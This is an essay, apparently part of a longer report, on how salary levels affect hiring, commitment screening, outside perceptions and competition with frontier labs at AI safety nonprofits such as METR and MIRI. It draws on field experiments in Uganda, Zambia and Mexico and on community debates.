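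### Who can't afford to take a low salary

A low salary excludes people who need more money, however much they care about the work. A researcher with Dana's skills and commitment but three children might need $280,000 and so turn down an offer of $220,000. Debt, medical bills and dependent relatives can have the same effect. Many safety nonprofits say they can't find senior people, who are more likely to have children and mortgages.

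A former employee of an American nonprofit outside AI safety said that its entry-level jobs in a large city paid $35,000, with no maternity leave and no employer pension contributions. By this account, the organisation still had more applicants than it could hire, and many of its hires had first worked there as unpaid interns. The former employee said that staff came disproportionately from comfortable backgrounds because other people couldn't afford to work for months without pay.

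Some people doubt that this justifies higher salaries for everyone. One participant in a debate about raising pay from $75,000 to $100,000 thought $75,000 was already a very high wage in most of Europe, where medical costs are low. They argued that if only 1% of good candidates needed $150,000, paying that to everyone would waste money and harm the culture. Others pointed to the cost of raising children in London or New York. Rent on a family home in inner London was about £2,000 a month at the time, which would take nearly all of a £30,000 salary after tax.

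The risk of excluding people who can't afford to take the job is therefore a stronger argument for raising the lowest salaries than the highest. Nearly everyone could live on the $285,548 at the bottom of METR's range for technical staff, though some might still refuse to give up equity in an AI lab. Paying parents more than childless colleagues for the same work would cost less than raising everyone's pay, but it could break employment law in some countries and would reward people who exaggerate their needs.

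Visa rules can also set a minimum salary. In July 2025 the UK raised the usual minimum for a Skilled Worker visa to £41,700 a year, which rules out foreign applicants for some junior jobs at charities. An American employer that sponsors an engineer for an H-1B work visa must pay at least the prevailing wage for that occupation and area. The engineer can't agree to take less, so one who wants to make a large salary sacrifice may have to accept the required wage and donate the difference.

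People with savings can more easily accept a low salary, and by the end of 2026 many of the wealthiest potential recruits were current or former lab employees with valuable shares. A nonprofit that pays little may therefore hire more of these shareholders. That would be awkward for an organisation that assesses or criticises the labs, because some of its staff would lose money if a lab's share price fell.

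### Whether salary decides who takes the job

Some employers have said that salary rarely matters in their hiring. In *Is the community short of software engineers after all*, Todd (2016) listed five organisations, including 80,000 Hours and GiveDirectly, that were trying to hire engineers who shared their values, and doubted that any had found it particularly easy. In the discussion that followed, 80,000 Hours said that salary had seldom been the deciding factor in its own hiring, although it seemed to matter more to engineers than to others.

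A critic asked how the charity would know whether low pay was deterring applicants. If 40 people would be good at a job and 36 of them won't work for less than $60,000, those 36 may never apply to an employer known to pay less. The employer then interviews only the other four, finds that they don't care much about money, and concludes that pay isn't a problem.

The charity replied that it often advertised jobs without stating the salary, and that many people it spoke to early on didn't know what it paid. If pay were putting off many good candidates, some of them should have reached the final negotiations and turned the job down. This is a fair reply, because people's minimum salaries vary, so those put off by pay are unlikely to all drop out early. But the critic thought that most people who knew the effective altruism movement had a rough idea of what its charities paid, and that for many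 engineers this pay meant a cut of about half. The reply is also weaker today for nonprofits in California, where employers with 15 or more staff have had to include pay ranges in job adverts since 2023. People who find the range too low can rule themselves out before anyone speaks to them.

80,000 Hours also said that people who cared little about salary tended to share the movement's values, so the candidates who cared most about money were rarely the ones it most wanted. One leader in the 2017 survey similarly argued that higher salaries wouldn't attract many top people because the most suitable candidates were also the most altruistic. An employer that believes this may see a request for more money as a sign of poor fit, and so never learn whether the candidate would have done the job well.

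Some evidence suggests that money alone can't attract certain people. By about 2022, people in the field had offered a few leading academics more than $500,000 a year to work on AI safety, and many had refused. Those in computer science were used to such offers from companies, and had presumably stayed at universities for other reasons. They are unusual, though, because anyone in their position who wanted a high salary would already have left for industry.

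A single nonprofit can't settle the question from its own records. To detect a rise in acceptance as large as the one in Mexico, from 43% to 58%, an employer would need to make about 170 offers at each of two salaries. At five offers a year, that would take nearly 70 years. Many employers could run the test together by randomly varying the pay they advertise on a shared job board. The 80,000 Hours job board listed more than 300 AI safety jobs in September 2025.

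## Whether low pay selects for commitment, and what pay signals

A higher salary attracts more applicants, but the extra ones may care less about the work. Some supporters of modest pay think its main advantage is that people who mostly want money will look elsewhere, so the nonprofit doesn't have to identify them.

### The screening argument

A person will accept a nonprofit's salary if it is higher than what they could earn elsewhere minus the pay they would give up to do the nonprofit's work. If two engineers could each earn $250,000 a year elsewhere, the one who doesn't care about the mission will refuse anything below $250,000. The one who would give up $80,000 a year for the mission will accept anything above $170,000. An offer of $200,000 therefore attracts only the engineer who cares about the mission.

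The employer doesn't need to know anyone's m for this to work. Anybody can say they care about AI safety, but someone who doesn't care won't give up $50,000 a year for it. Economists call this a costly signal, an act that is believable evidence of a trait because it is too expensive for people without the trait.

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann suggested a version of this argument in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). Donors often can't check what a charity does with their money. The law gives them some protection by forbidding nonprofits to distribute profits, and Hansmann thought low salaries might give them more by attracting managers who care more about the quality of the service than about their income. This assumes that people who care less about their own income are more trustworthy with donors' money.

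Femida Handy and Eliakim Katz developed the idea in *The Wage Differential between Nonprofit Institutions and Corporations* (1998). In their account, a nonprofit that offers managers lower cash wages gets managers who are committed to its cause, because the others turn the job down. Donors then have more reason to trust the organisation. The wage separates the two groups only if committed and uncommitted managers have roughly similar alternatives.

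Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak's *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005) models workers who are equally able but care about different missions, and whose effort employers can't fully observe. Someone who shares the employer's mission will work hard without a large bonus, so everyone gains when people join organisations whose goals they share. Lower pay is a result of good matching in this model, and an employer that cut pay without attracting better-matched people would only get less effort.

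### When outside options differ

Low pay can turn away committed candidates and still attract indifferent ones, because candidates for AI safety jobs have very different outside options. Suppose a nonprofit offers $200,000. A researcher who could earn $600,000 at a lab and would give up to $250,000 of it for the mission needs at least $350,000, so she refuses. An applicant who doesn't care about the mission but could earn only $150,000 elsewhere accepts.

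A person who accepts a salary s when their best alternative pays R shows only that m, the value they place on the work, is at least R − s. If Dana accepts the nonprofit's package of $250,000 instead of the lab's $610,000, she shows that the work is worth at least $360,000 a year to her. A person who accepts $200,000 when their best alternative pays $150,000 hasn't shown any commitment, and might even dislike the work a little.

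The next table extends the example to 300 qualified people. A third could earn $150,000 elsewhere, a third $300,000 and a third $600,000. In each group, half would give up $250,000 a year for the mission and half would give up nothing.

| Salary offered | Committed people who would accept | Indifferent people who would accept | Share committed | People with a $600,000 alternative who would accept |
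|---|---|---|---|---|
| $140,000 | 100 | 0 | 100% | None |
| $200,000 | 100 | 50 | 67% | None |
| $360,000 | 150 | 100 | 60% | 50, all committed |
| $610,000 | 150 | 150 | 50% | 100, half of them committed |

Cutting the offer from $360,000 to $200,000 raises the share of committed people only from 60% to 67%, and loses every committed person with a $600,000 alternative. A salary of $140,000 keeps out everyone who is indifferent, so a nonprofit that doesn't need people with lab offers could use low pay as a filter. A nonprofit that needs them would do better at $360,000, provided it can tell who has such an offer, because anyone who turns down $600,000 for $360,000 must care about the mission.

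The value of m also depends on things other than commitment. A researcher may accept less because the nonprofit lets her publish freely, or because she likes its hours or its city. Many people take large pay cuts to work in universities and government for such reasons. The value of m also depends on how much money a person needs. Counting benefits, Dana's minimum base salary of $180,000 puts her m at $400,000. A parent of three with the same lab offer and the same concern about AI, who needs $280,000, has an m of only $300,000. If someone turns down a low salary, the nonprofit can't tell from that alone whether they care less or need more.

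### Advertised earnings in Uganda

The best evidence that pay can attract the wrong people comes from the Ugandan village health job. In 2012, BRAC, a large development charity, was recruiting women to visit households, give health advice and check on pregnant women and new mothers. The recruits also sold goods such as soap, salt and cooking oil, and earned a margin on those sales instead of a wage.

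Earnings varied so much that BRAC could truthfully describe them in different ways. According to Deserranno's *Essays in Development Economics* (2015), existing workers earned between 7,000 and 200,000 Ugandan shillings a month (about $2 to $59), with an average of 30,000 (about $9). Deserranno randomly assigned 315 villages to one of three leaflets. One said that workers earned "at least" the minimum, another gave the average, and the third said that they earned "up to" the maximum. The job and its actual pay were the same in every village.

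She also showed the leaflets to more than 6,800 women in other villages and asked half of them what they thought of the job. According to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, 40.3% of those who saw the lowest figure thought people did the job mainly for private gain, and the share was 6.9 percentage points higher among those who saw the highest. The women who saw the highest figure didn't expect harder work or longer hours than those who saw the lowest, but they did expect to spend more of their time selling.

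The highest figure attracted about three applicants per vacancy, compared with two for the lowest. But women who had volunteered in health care were 36% less likely to apply when they saw the highest figure, while women who had never volunteered were three times as likely. Deserranno also gave the 301 women BRAC hired a chance to donate privately to a public health charity. Those who had seen the highest figure gave 55% less than those who had seen the lowest.

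*Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) reports that the more public-spirited hires performed about 17% better. Over two years, 27% of all the hires left, and most of those who left had donated nothing, according to *Does higher pay always attract better candidates?* (Deserranno, 2015). Women who had seen the highest figure were 14 percentage points more likely to leave than women who had seen the lowest.

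Some of them probably left because they had expected good earnings and were disappointed to get the same as everyone else. When Deserranno adjusted for how public-spirited the women were, the gap in departures shrank by 40% and was no longer statistically significant. Selection therefore explains part of the gap, but a nonprofit that pays the salary it advertises should lose fewer people than BRAC did.

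The average figure had milder effects. It attracted more women who had never volunteered, without clearly putting off those who had. Women who saw it expected to earn more than women who saw the lowest figure, but only the highest figure made women see the job as less useful to the community.

The setting also suited the screening argument because the women differed so little in ability that higher advertised pay could do little to attract more able applicants. They all belonged to BRAC's microfinance groups and could read, and applicants who had seen different leaflets had about the same education and current earnings. BRAC later changed its recruitment to stress that the job was voluntary and to say less about the earnings.

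### Advertised careers in Zambia

Zambia's government recruited for a similar job in 2010, with different results. It wanted two health workers for each of 167 rural communities. Ashraf and colleagues randomly assigned 48 districts to recruitment posters that emphasised either serving the community or the chance to become a nurse or clinical officer. Neither poster mentioned a wage. Everyone hired had the same prospects and trained together for a year, so later differences in their work probably came from who had applied.

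The career posters attracted applicants whose school exam results were better by about a fifth of a standard deviation. These applicants also scored lower on a measure of concern for their community (2.34 compared with 2.51), but a gap that size would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The evidence for the often-repeated claim that the career posters attracted less caring applicants is therefore weak.

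The gap disappeared among the people hired, with both groups scoring 2.55 on concern for the community. Hires from the career districts still had better exam results. Over 18 months, they made 29% more household visits, held twice as many community meetings and were no more likely to quit. About 30% more women in their areas gave birth at a health centre.

Ashraf and colleagues explain this with a model in which more able people have better alternatives, so they apply for a modestly paid health job only if they care a lot about it. The most able applicants are therefore also the ones who care most, and better career prospects attract more of them. The table above shows the same pattern at $360,000, where everyone who turns down $600,000 to take the job is committed.

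### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is that BRAC was unknown in the Ugandan villages and its job combined health care with selling, so people used the pay to guess which part mattered more. The Zambian posters advertised a government health job that involved no selling.

The selection panels in Zambia also had more applicants to choose from than BRAC did. They interviewed nearly five people for each post and gave most weight to exam results, so they could pass over weaker applicants who mainly wanted a career. BRAC had only two or three applicants per post. It favoured candidates who valued the job's effect on the community, but it couldn't hire experienced volunteers who never applied.

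The rewards also differed. A career in the health ministry offers more chances to help people as well as more money, so it may appeal to people who would be suspicious of a large cash payment. The Zambian experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of cash pay. But the Mexican experiment, which did vary the wage, found no loss of motivation among applicants.

Ashraf and colleagues name three conditions for a result like theirs. People must know the job does good, the employer must be able to recognise ability, and other employers must reward ability more than this job does. AI safety nonprofits easily meet the last condition, since labs pay their best researchers so much. They only partly meet the second, since hiring tests are imperfect. Whether they meet the first depends on the organisation. Applicants already know what METR does, but a new, unknown nonprofit is in BRAC's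 position. If it advertises $450,000, applicants may reasonably wonder whether it is really a start-up.

### The 2022 dispute over shared values

In 2022 effective altruists argued about whether rising salaries would weaken their organisations' commitment to doing the most good. The person who raised the worry had spent two and a half years in protest movements on about £800 a month. He was concerned that more organisations were regularly paying $150,000 or more, or at least 20% above the market rate. He had no objection to salaries of around $80,000 and was not defending poverty wages.

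He gave two reasons why nearly everyone in a small organisation should share its values. The first is that most jobs involve judgement that a manager can't check. A researcher who cares less about impact may choose the question that interests her most, and an operations manager may hire people like himself, gradually changing the organisation. The second is that staff influence one another. He had seen two less committed people in a group of about ten cause so much conflict that some of the best staff nearly left.

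Another participant suggested that high pay might put off some of the most committed candidates. If a job pays $250,000, an altruist may reason that a good person will probably fill it even if they don't apply, and that they would be more useful elsewhere. This could happen only if they believe the employer has several other candidates who are about as good. Many organisations say they can't find even one good candidate for their senior posts.

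The main reply was that willingness to accept low pay doesn't show whether someone shares an organisation's values. Some committed people won't work for a low salary, and many people from ordinary charities will, without caring much about which problems matter most. The person who raised the worry doubted that many outsiders would apply for work as unusual as AI safety when they could earn the same working on climate change. His critic replied that they did apply, often with only a shallow understanding of the movement, and that a modest salary didn't put them off because they were used to charity pay.

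The critic also cited survey research he had worked on. It measured how willing members of the public were to give up resources for others, including distant strangers, and how much they cared about choosing the most effective way to help. The correlation between the two was about 0.24. If both traits follow a bell curve, a person who is more willing than average to make sacrifices has a 58% chance of caring more than average about effectiveness, compared with 50% if the traits were unrelated.

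Another researcher thought this understated the connection. A correlation of 0.24 is respectable for personality research, and a different measure of altruism from the same study gave 0.39, which would raise the 58% to about 63%. He also warned that the survey's questions were chosen partly because they predicted interest in effective altruism, which could distort the correlation in either direction. And the survey didn't ask anyone to take a pay cut. Even at 0.39, willingness to sacrifice would be a weak test of whether someone chooses research questions well. The person who had raised the worry accepted much of this and said he had been treating the two traits as one.

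The participants also disagreed about whether salaries were above the market. One charity was offering £58,400 for an operations specialist with a year's experience, while a project manager with two or three years' experience at a London law firm earned £40,000 to £50,000. A defender replied that the right comparison is what these organisations' hires could earn elsewhere, and that many had lucrative alternatives in technology, consulting or finance. Several people had taken pay cuts of more than 70%. Both sides could be right, because some junior staff in Britain said that these charities were their best-paid option. For them, the salary was already above R and didn't test commitment, even if it still did for a colleague who had left a bank.

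Nobody has tested whether high pay changes an organisation's values over time. Anthropic is a possible example, since it started with a small group from the AI safety community and now has more than 5,000 well-paid employees. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that three former employees and two other people familiar with the company said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Anthropic says it remains true to its original vision. If its culture did change, the cause could be the customers, investors or competitors it gained over the same years rather than the salaries.

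### Asking candidates instead

If low pay is a poor filter, an employer can try to judge candidates' values directly. Anthropic particularly needs to do this because its pay attracts people whatever they believe. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) cites one unnamed source who said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was worried that new recruits were coming for the money. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI’s biggest salaries* records the retort that his company pays the most.

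Every candidate at Anthropic has a "culture interview" with an employee the company nominated for the task. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, one applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Others remembered a more general question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee said the company suggests questions to interviewers but doesn't fully script them, which may explain the difference. Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral dilemma they have faced and what they did about it.

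A candidate loses nothing by giving the answer the interviewer wants, and may gain a job worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year more than their next-best offer. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that some candidates spend more than $4,000 on coaching. Mills found posts suggesting that the shares question was already in use in 2025, and the news had covered it by August 2026.

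Suppose half of all candidates are committed, and 95% of them give a good answer. If only 40% of the others do, a good answer raises the chance that a candidate is committed from 50% to 70%. Once coaching brings the others up to 90%, a good answer raises it only to 51%. The interview may still catch people who haven't prepared, but there will be fewer of them as more candidates hear about the question.

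The question can also count against honest people. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, that they had admitted they wouldn't be happy if the shares fell to zero, and that the interviewer hadn't seemed to like this. But someone can support a decision that makes their shares worthless and still be unhappy about losing the money. If interviewers fail candidates for that answer, they may reject someone who would tell the truth about a safety problem in favor of someone who rehearsed their answer.

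Asking about past dilemmas is probably more useful, because candidates have to supply details and interviewers can ask follow-up questions or check with someone who was there. What people have already done is even better evidence. In Uganda, women who had volunteered in health care were 13 percentage points less likely to quit, and Deserranno recorded their volunteering before they had heard about the job. A safety nonprofit could similarly look for unpaid research, regular donations or a refusal to work on something harmful. Some applicants will do these things because they learn that employers value them, but they will still have spent the time or money.

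This kind of evidence also favours people who had time or money to spare, just as low pay does. A candidate who spent her weekends caring for a relative may have no volunteering to show. But an interviewer can ask about her circumstances and make allowances, while a salary of $120,000 is the same for everyone.

Interviews can't fully replace the choices people make before they apply. In Zambia, everything Ashraf and colleagues had measured about the hires, including exam results and concern for the community, explained only 44% of the difference in household visits. The career posters had attracted people who were better at the job in ways that a careful employer couldn't have seen. This supports designing the whole job offer to attract the right people, but in Zambia the better offer attracted them rather than the more modest one.

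Some participants in the 2022 dispute saw a salary sacrifice as a useful extra check on commitment, because giving up $100,000 a year stays hard even as more people learn to imitate how effective altruists talk. The critic thought outright deception was a smaller problem than people who sincerely fool themselves about how useful their projects are. A pay cut doesn't identify those people, and it could make the problem worse, since someone who has given up a lot for a project may find it harder to admit that it has failed.

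Refusing a large offer is also a costly signal of commitment, if the person gives something up by refusing. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million* (Burleigh, 2025) reports Amodei's claim that many of his staff had turned down Meta, which was offering AI researchers huge sums. Amodei treated this as loyalty to the mission. But the staff who stayed kept Anthropic shares that were about to rise enormously in value, so refusing Meta may have been the more profitable choice for some of them.

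A nonprofit has an advantage here because it has no shares to offer. When a researcher turns down a lab to join METR, the size of the sacrifice is fairly clear, even at METR's high salaries. METR would learn little more by lowering its pay. If a candidate with a firm lab offer worth $1 million a year accepts $400,000 from METR, she has already shown that she would give up at least $600,000 a year.

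### How donors and critics read salaries

Pay also affects what outsiders think of an organisation. Few donors can judge whether AI safety research is good, but many can look up the director's salary on Form 990. A director who takes $100,000 when they could earn $400,000 seems to be acting in good faith, and by Hansmann's argument, donors are probably right to find this reassuring.

But the donor has to know what the director could earn elsewhere, and the form doesn't include that. A director who takes $100,000 and could earn $90,000 elsewhere looks as restrained as one who could earn much more. Donors also can't tell from a director's restraint whether the research is worth funding. Large funders such as Coefficient Giving can examine the work itself, so low pay is more likely to impress small donors, journalists and politicians, who have less time and information.

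High pay can lead critics to suspect that an organization's leaders have a financial motive for their claims. MIRI's leaders argue that superhuman AI is likely to kill everyone, and its reported salaries of $600,000 for Eliezer Yudkowsky and $235,000 for Nate Soares have become part of the argument over whether to believe them. One critic brought up the salaries in an online exchange about Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate people's jobs. Some people suspected Mechanize's founders of dismissing the dangers of AI because their business depended on it. The critic said the same suspicion applied to MIRI, because if its leaders announced that the risk of extinction was very low, donations would probably dry up and both men would lose their jobs.

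A defender replied that AI companies pay far more. If Mechanize succeeded, one of its founders would probably become a billionaire. Companies and governments would also find Yudkowsky and Soares's knowledge of AI risks useful. If Yudkowsky decided that extinction was unlikely and turned to smaller problems in AI alignment, donors who shared his outlook might keep funding MIRI, and he might attract new ones by moving closer to mainstream opinion.

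The strength of the financial motive depends on R, as in the screening argument, but R is now the pay in the best job a person could get after abandoning their view. Someone paid s to hold a view would lose s − R a year by abandoning it. If Yudkowsky could earn $600,000 elsewhere after changing his mind, he has no financial reason to keep his views, but if he could earn only $150,000, changing his mind would cost him $450,000 a year. The dispute over whether the two men's skills are useful in other jobs is therefore mainly about the size of R.

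The defender's comparisons with AI companies support the defense only if Yudkowsky and Soares could get those jobs. Another participant thought the figures also showed how lucrative concern about AI had become, since a nonprofit was paying interns at a rate of more than $200,000 a year. In this person's view, both sides of the AI debate had financial reasons to think AI was very important. The participant contrasted them with people who work on malaria or factory farming, where holding strong views pays much less.

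The history supports Yudkowsky's sincerity. Even the participant who found the salaries too high accepted that Yudkowsky had been making dramatic predictions about technology on mailing lists since he was a teenager, long before anyone paid him well for it. As late as 2012, MIRI's predecessor was offering new staff $3,000 a month. This is good evidence that money didn't lead him to his views, but weaker evidence that it doesn't influence whether he keeps them. A financial motive is at most a reason to examine his arguments rather than take his word for them, and isn't evidence that they are wrong.

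A pay cut would not fully answer this kind of criticism. If MIRI halved Yudkowsky's salary to $300,000, a critic who thought he could earn only $150,000 elsewhere would still see a motive of $150,000 a year. Critics could also point to the status that comes with leading a movement, which doesn't depend on salary. A cut might help MIRI somewhat with the wider public, because $600,000 is an easy number to quote, but MIRI would have to weigh that against the risk of losing someone it considers hard to replace.

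### Pressure on colleagues

Colleagues notice salary sacrifices too, and may feel pressure to match them. In the 2022 dispute, one participant called others' large pay cuts inspiring. Another replied that they deserved less credit, because for many people, himself included, working on something they believed in was worth a large pay cut for selfish reasons. Admiration for pay cuts is uncomfortable for people who haven't taken one.

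Suppose five colleagues differ in commitment, from 5 for the most committed to 1 for the least. Outsiders can't tell who is who, so their best guess for each person is the average, 3. If the most committed person publicly waives part of her salary, the average for the other four falls to 2.5. The person at 4 now looks less committed than before and can correct this only by waiving pay too, which lowers the average for the remaining three to 2. If this continues, nearly everyone ends up on lower pay, and the sacrifices no longer distinguish the most committed people from the rest.

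In practice it will stop sooner, because some people can't afford to join in. An employee who supports her parents may then look like the least committed person in the office when she just has the highest bills. She may also be the most likely to leave for a better-paid job, and her colleagues may take that as proof that she wasn't committed.

An employer can avoid much of this by keeping salary sacrifices confidential, so that only the payroll staff know who has made one. Employees who want to leave money with the organisation can still do so, and nobody has to explain why they haven't. But the nonprofit then can't use the sacrifices to impress donors, unless it publishes only a total for the whole staff. In an organisation of five people, even a total would let most of them guess who had contributed.

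## Competing with frontier labs for staff

Even a candidate who cares about the mission may prefer to work at a frontier lab. A lab can also outbid any nonprofit for someone it badly wants, because a slightly better model can earn the lab more than a nonprofit spends in a decade.

### Why star researchers earn so much

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough estimates of yearly pay in AI research. A postdoctoral researcher earns about $50,000, most researchers at frontier labs earn around $1 million or more, and a few stars earn over $30 million.

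Star employees may be only slightly better than their colleagues. The economist Sherwin Rosen showed that small differences in ability can lead to huge differences in pay when one person's work reaches a very large market and several less able people can't replace the best one. Few people remember who came second to Usain Bolt in the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics, although Bolt won by only 0.12 seconds.

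AI research meets both conditions. One improvement to the models behind ChatGPT reaches almost a billion users. Computing power also limits how many large experiments a lab can run, so hiring more people can't make up for choosing poor experiments. In Epoch's example, a lab can run ten large experiments at a time. A star researcher learns something useful from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers adds little, because they learn from the same two.

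The same reasoning applies to computing budgets. Suppose a researcher's judgement makes each dollar spent on computing 1% more productive. That is worth $50 million a year to a lab that spends $5 billion a year on research computing, but only $50,000 to a nonprofit that spends $5 million. The lab could pay this researcher $20 million and still gain from the hire, while the benefit to the nonprofit would be far less than an ordinary salary.

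Epoch mentions other causes. Labs think they are in a race for an enormous prize, and top researchers often manage teams and know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run. The labs may also overestimate how much researcher quality matters.

The biggest reported offers date from 2025, when competition for talent pushed packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) in Axios. Epoch describes Meta's $100 million offers to OpenAI researchers as alleged. The shares in such packages are usually earned over several years, so the totals aren't comparable to a year's salary.

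If Epoch is right, a safety nonprofit that can't hire stars loses less than you'd expect from the difference in pay, because someone who earns $1 million at a lab may be nearly as good as someone who earns $30 million. The loss is greater if a few people produce most of the valuable safety research, which is possible but hard to measure.

### METR's shortage of people

METR's base salaries are close to the labs', so it is a good test of whether high base pay is enough to recruit staff. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said that the main limit on AI safety research was people rather than money. She wanted METR to be many times larger and could raise the funds, but it had only 35 staff, despite offering up to $503,000 a year.

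METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. This would pay all 35 staff for more than four years at roughly $455,000 per person a year, including benefits. METR has also begun to offer more for rare skills. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a critical blog post, cites an advert for a cyberforensics specialist at $402,048 to $578,583. The bottom of that range is 41% higher than the bottom of METR's June range for technical staff.

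But an employer that can't find enough suitable people at $400,000 may be able to find them at $1.3 million. Anthropic, which pays far more in total, grew more than fivefold in under two years. Barnes's remark shows that METR has more money than it can spend on suitable people at its current salaries, but it doesn't show that higher pay would fail to attract more of them.

METR's president, Chris Painter, said that more lab employees might join if there were a clear system of regulation, even though METR offers similar pay without equity. One bill under discussion would require large AI developers to have outside safety audits, which would give METR's work more official weight. Painter seems to see the lack of equity as a drawback that some people would accept, but he was predicting the choices of people who had not yet had to give it up.

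METR may need skills that few people have. Curi reports that the best researchers are in extraordinarily short supply, even for labs that pay them fortunes. Higher pay at METR would draw some of them from other employers but wouldn't increase their number. Neev Parikh, a researcher at METR, said he would be happy to see the whole field grow tenfold, which no single employer could achieve by raising salaries.

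The supply of potential recruits isn't tiny, however. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter warning that AI might be developing faster than people could control it. Many presumably have relevant skills, and they share at least some of METR's concerns. If 1% of them joined METR, its staff would grow by more than a third.

Some candidates may prefer the labs for reasons other than pay. Labs offer unreleased models, far more computing power and thousands of colleagues. METR has narrowed the gap in access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting access similar to that of employees, and several labs give METR free use of their models. If access was a major obstacle to hiring, METR should now find it easier to hire, at least for that team.

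These explanations probably apply to different people. A shortage of skills best explains why METR can't find enough senior researchers, since the labs struggle to find them too. The equity gap helps explain why so few qualified researchers choose METR. For the lab employees who signed the letter, it is hard to tell how much their shares influenced them and how much the work did.

There is little public data on moves between labs and nonprofits. In one online exchange, METR said it tried not to draw people away from other useful work. A reader recognised about half the names on its staff list as people who had been around AI safety for four to eight years, and thought they would probably be doing related work if METR didn't exist. If so, many of METR's hires would otherwise have worked for other safety groups rather than the labs.

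METR could learn more by asking people who turn it down why they did. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they rejected. People who refuse a nonprofit may be embarrassed to say that they wanted more money, but METR could also check where they went and what that employer pays.

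### What nonprofits offer besides pay

Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR. She said her time there convinced her the industry needed an organisation that could assess AI companies without depending on them. Bharat Chandar and Kevin Frazier, academics at Stanford and the University of Texas, explain a similar choice in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026). They worry that as labs hire more professors and students, society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build.

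Researchers who turn down a lab job also give up access to models that are months ahead of the public ones. At OpenAI, AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day the median researcher works. For a scientist who wants to study the newest systems, this access could be worth as much as a large raise.

These accounts show that independence matters to some people, but not how much pay they would give up for it. Barnes left when lab shares were worth far less than in 2026, and Chandar and Frazier could stay in their university jobs. People who make such a choice may also remember their nobler reasons better than their other ones. A stronger test would measure how many people with firm lab offers choose a nonprofit, and how much equity they turn down.

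Labs also attract people who want to do good. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its reputation for responsible practices. Some think they can change more from inside a lab, and recent events partly support this view. Curi reports that OpenAI researchers openly criticised a political group that favoured the AI industry, and that the company's president then dropped plans to give the group another $25 million. Employees also say they helped persuade OpenAI to support regulation in several states.

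The labs' most valued researchers can speak surprisingly freely because their employers can't easily replace them. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns. This freedom has limits, though, and Curi also reports that OpenAI fired three employees in autumn 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Less sought-after employees presumably have to be more careful.

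Nonprofit researchers aren't completely free to publish either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers when a conclusion depended on redacted evidence. Ottenheimer notes that when METR investigated an incident at OpenAI, OpenAI had the right to redact the report and commented on its "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone".

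A nonprofit can most credibly promise this kind of freedom to people whose work doesn't require a lab's confidential information. A policy researcher who uses public documents can criticise any lab without asking permission, but an evaluator who wants to inspect an unreleased model has to accept the lab's conditions, wherever they work.

### How lab shares hold people in place and later free them

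Suppose Leo joined a lab two years ago with a grant of $1 million in shares, to be earned over four years, and the share price has since risen tenfold. He has earned half the shares, now worth $5 million. If he moves to a nonprofit today, he keeps those but loses the other half, worth $2.5 million a year for the next two years, even if the nonprofit matches his base salary.

In two years, Leo can leave without losing any of his grant. If the price hasn't changed, his shares will be worth $10 million. If tax takes half and he spends 4% of the rest each year, he will have $200,000 a year on top of any salary. He could comfortably work for a nonprofit, with or without pay.

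A rise in the share price therefore makes people less likely to leave at first, but better able to afford it later. The lab can delay Leo's departure by giving him another grant, and it has most reason to do this for the people it values most. Curi reports that elite researchers also get favourable vesting schedules, which set when they earn their shares. If these schedules let them earn shares sooner, they could also leave sooner.

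Limits on selling shares work differently, because Leo keeps the shares he has earned if he leaves, even if he can't sell them yet. But he may not feel able to take a lower salary until he has the cash. Most Anthropic employees can't sell the bulk of their shares until mid-May 2027, so nonprofits may find them easier to recruit after that.

Fore reports that an estimated 598 Anthropic employees, not counting the founders, each had at least $100 million at the IPO price. Someone with that much money is unlikely to choose one nonprofit over another because it pays $200,000 more. A nonprofit would do better to offer them an important problem, good colleagues and real responsibility.

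Pay matters more to people who haven't joined a lab yet, or who joined after most of the rise. They would give up a normal equity grant rather than one that has grown tenfold, and they have less money to fall back on. A nonprofit with $500,000 a year to spend on competing with labs could therefore achieve more by improving its offers to new candidates than by trying to recruit Leo halfway through his grant.

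METR refuses donations made or directed by frontier lab employees, so people newly rich from working at a lab can't support it with money while they're still employed there, though they can leave to work at METR. Other safety nonprofits may accept such donations.

### Whether evaluators with lab ties can judge labs freely

An evaluator who has $10 million in a lab's shares loses $100,000 if a critical report lowers the share price by 1%. Someone who hopes to work at the lab may have even more at stake. Total compensation at Anthropic averages about $830,000 a year more than at METR, so an evaluator might fear losing that much each year by offending Anthropic. Raising METR's pay by $100,000 would reduce that potential loss by only about an eighth.

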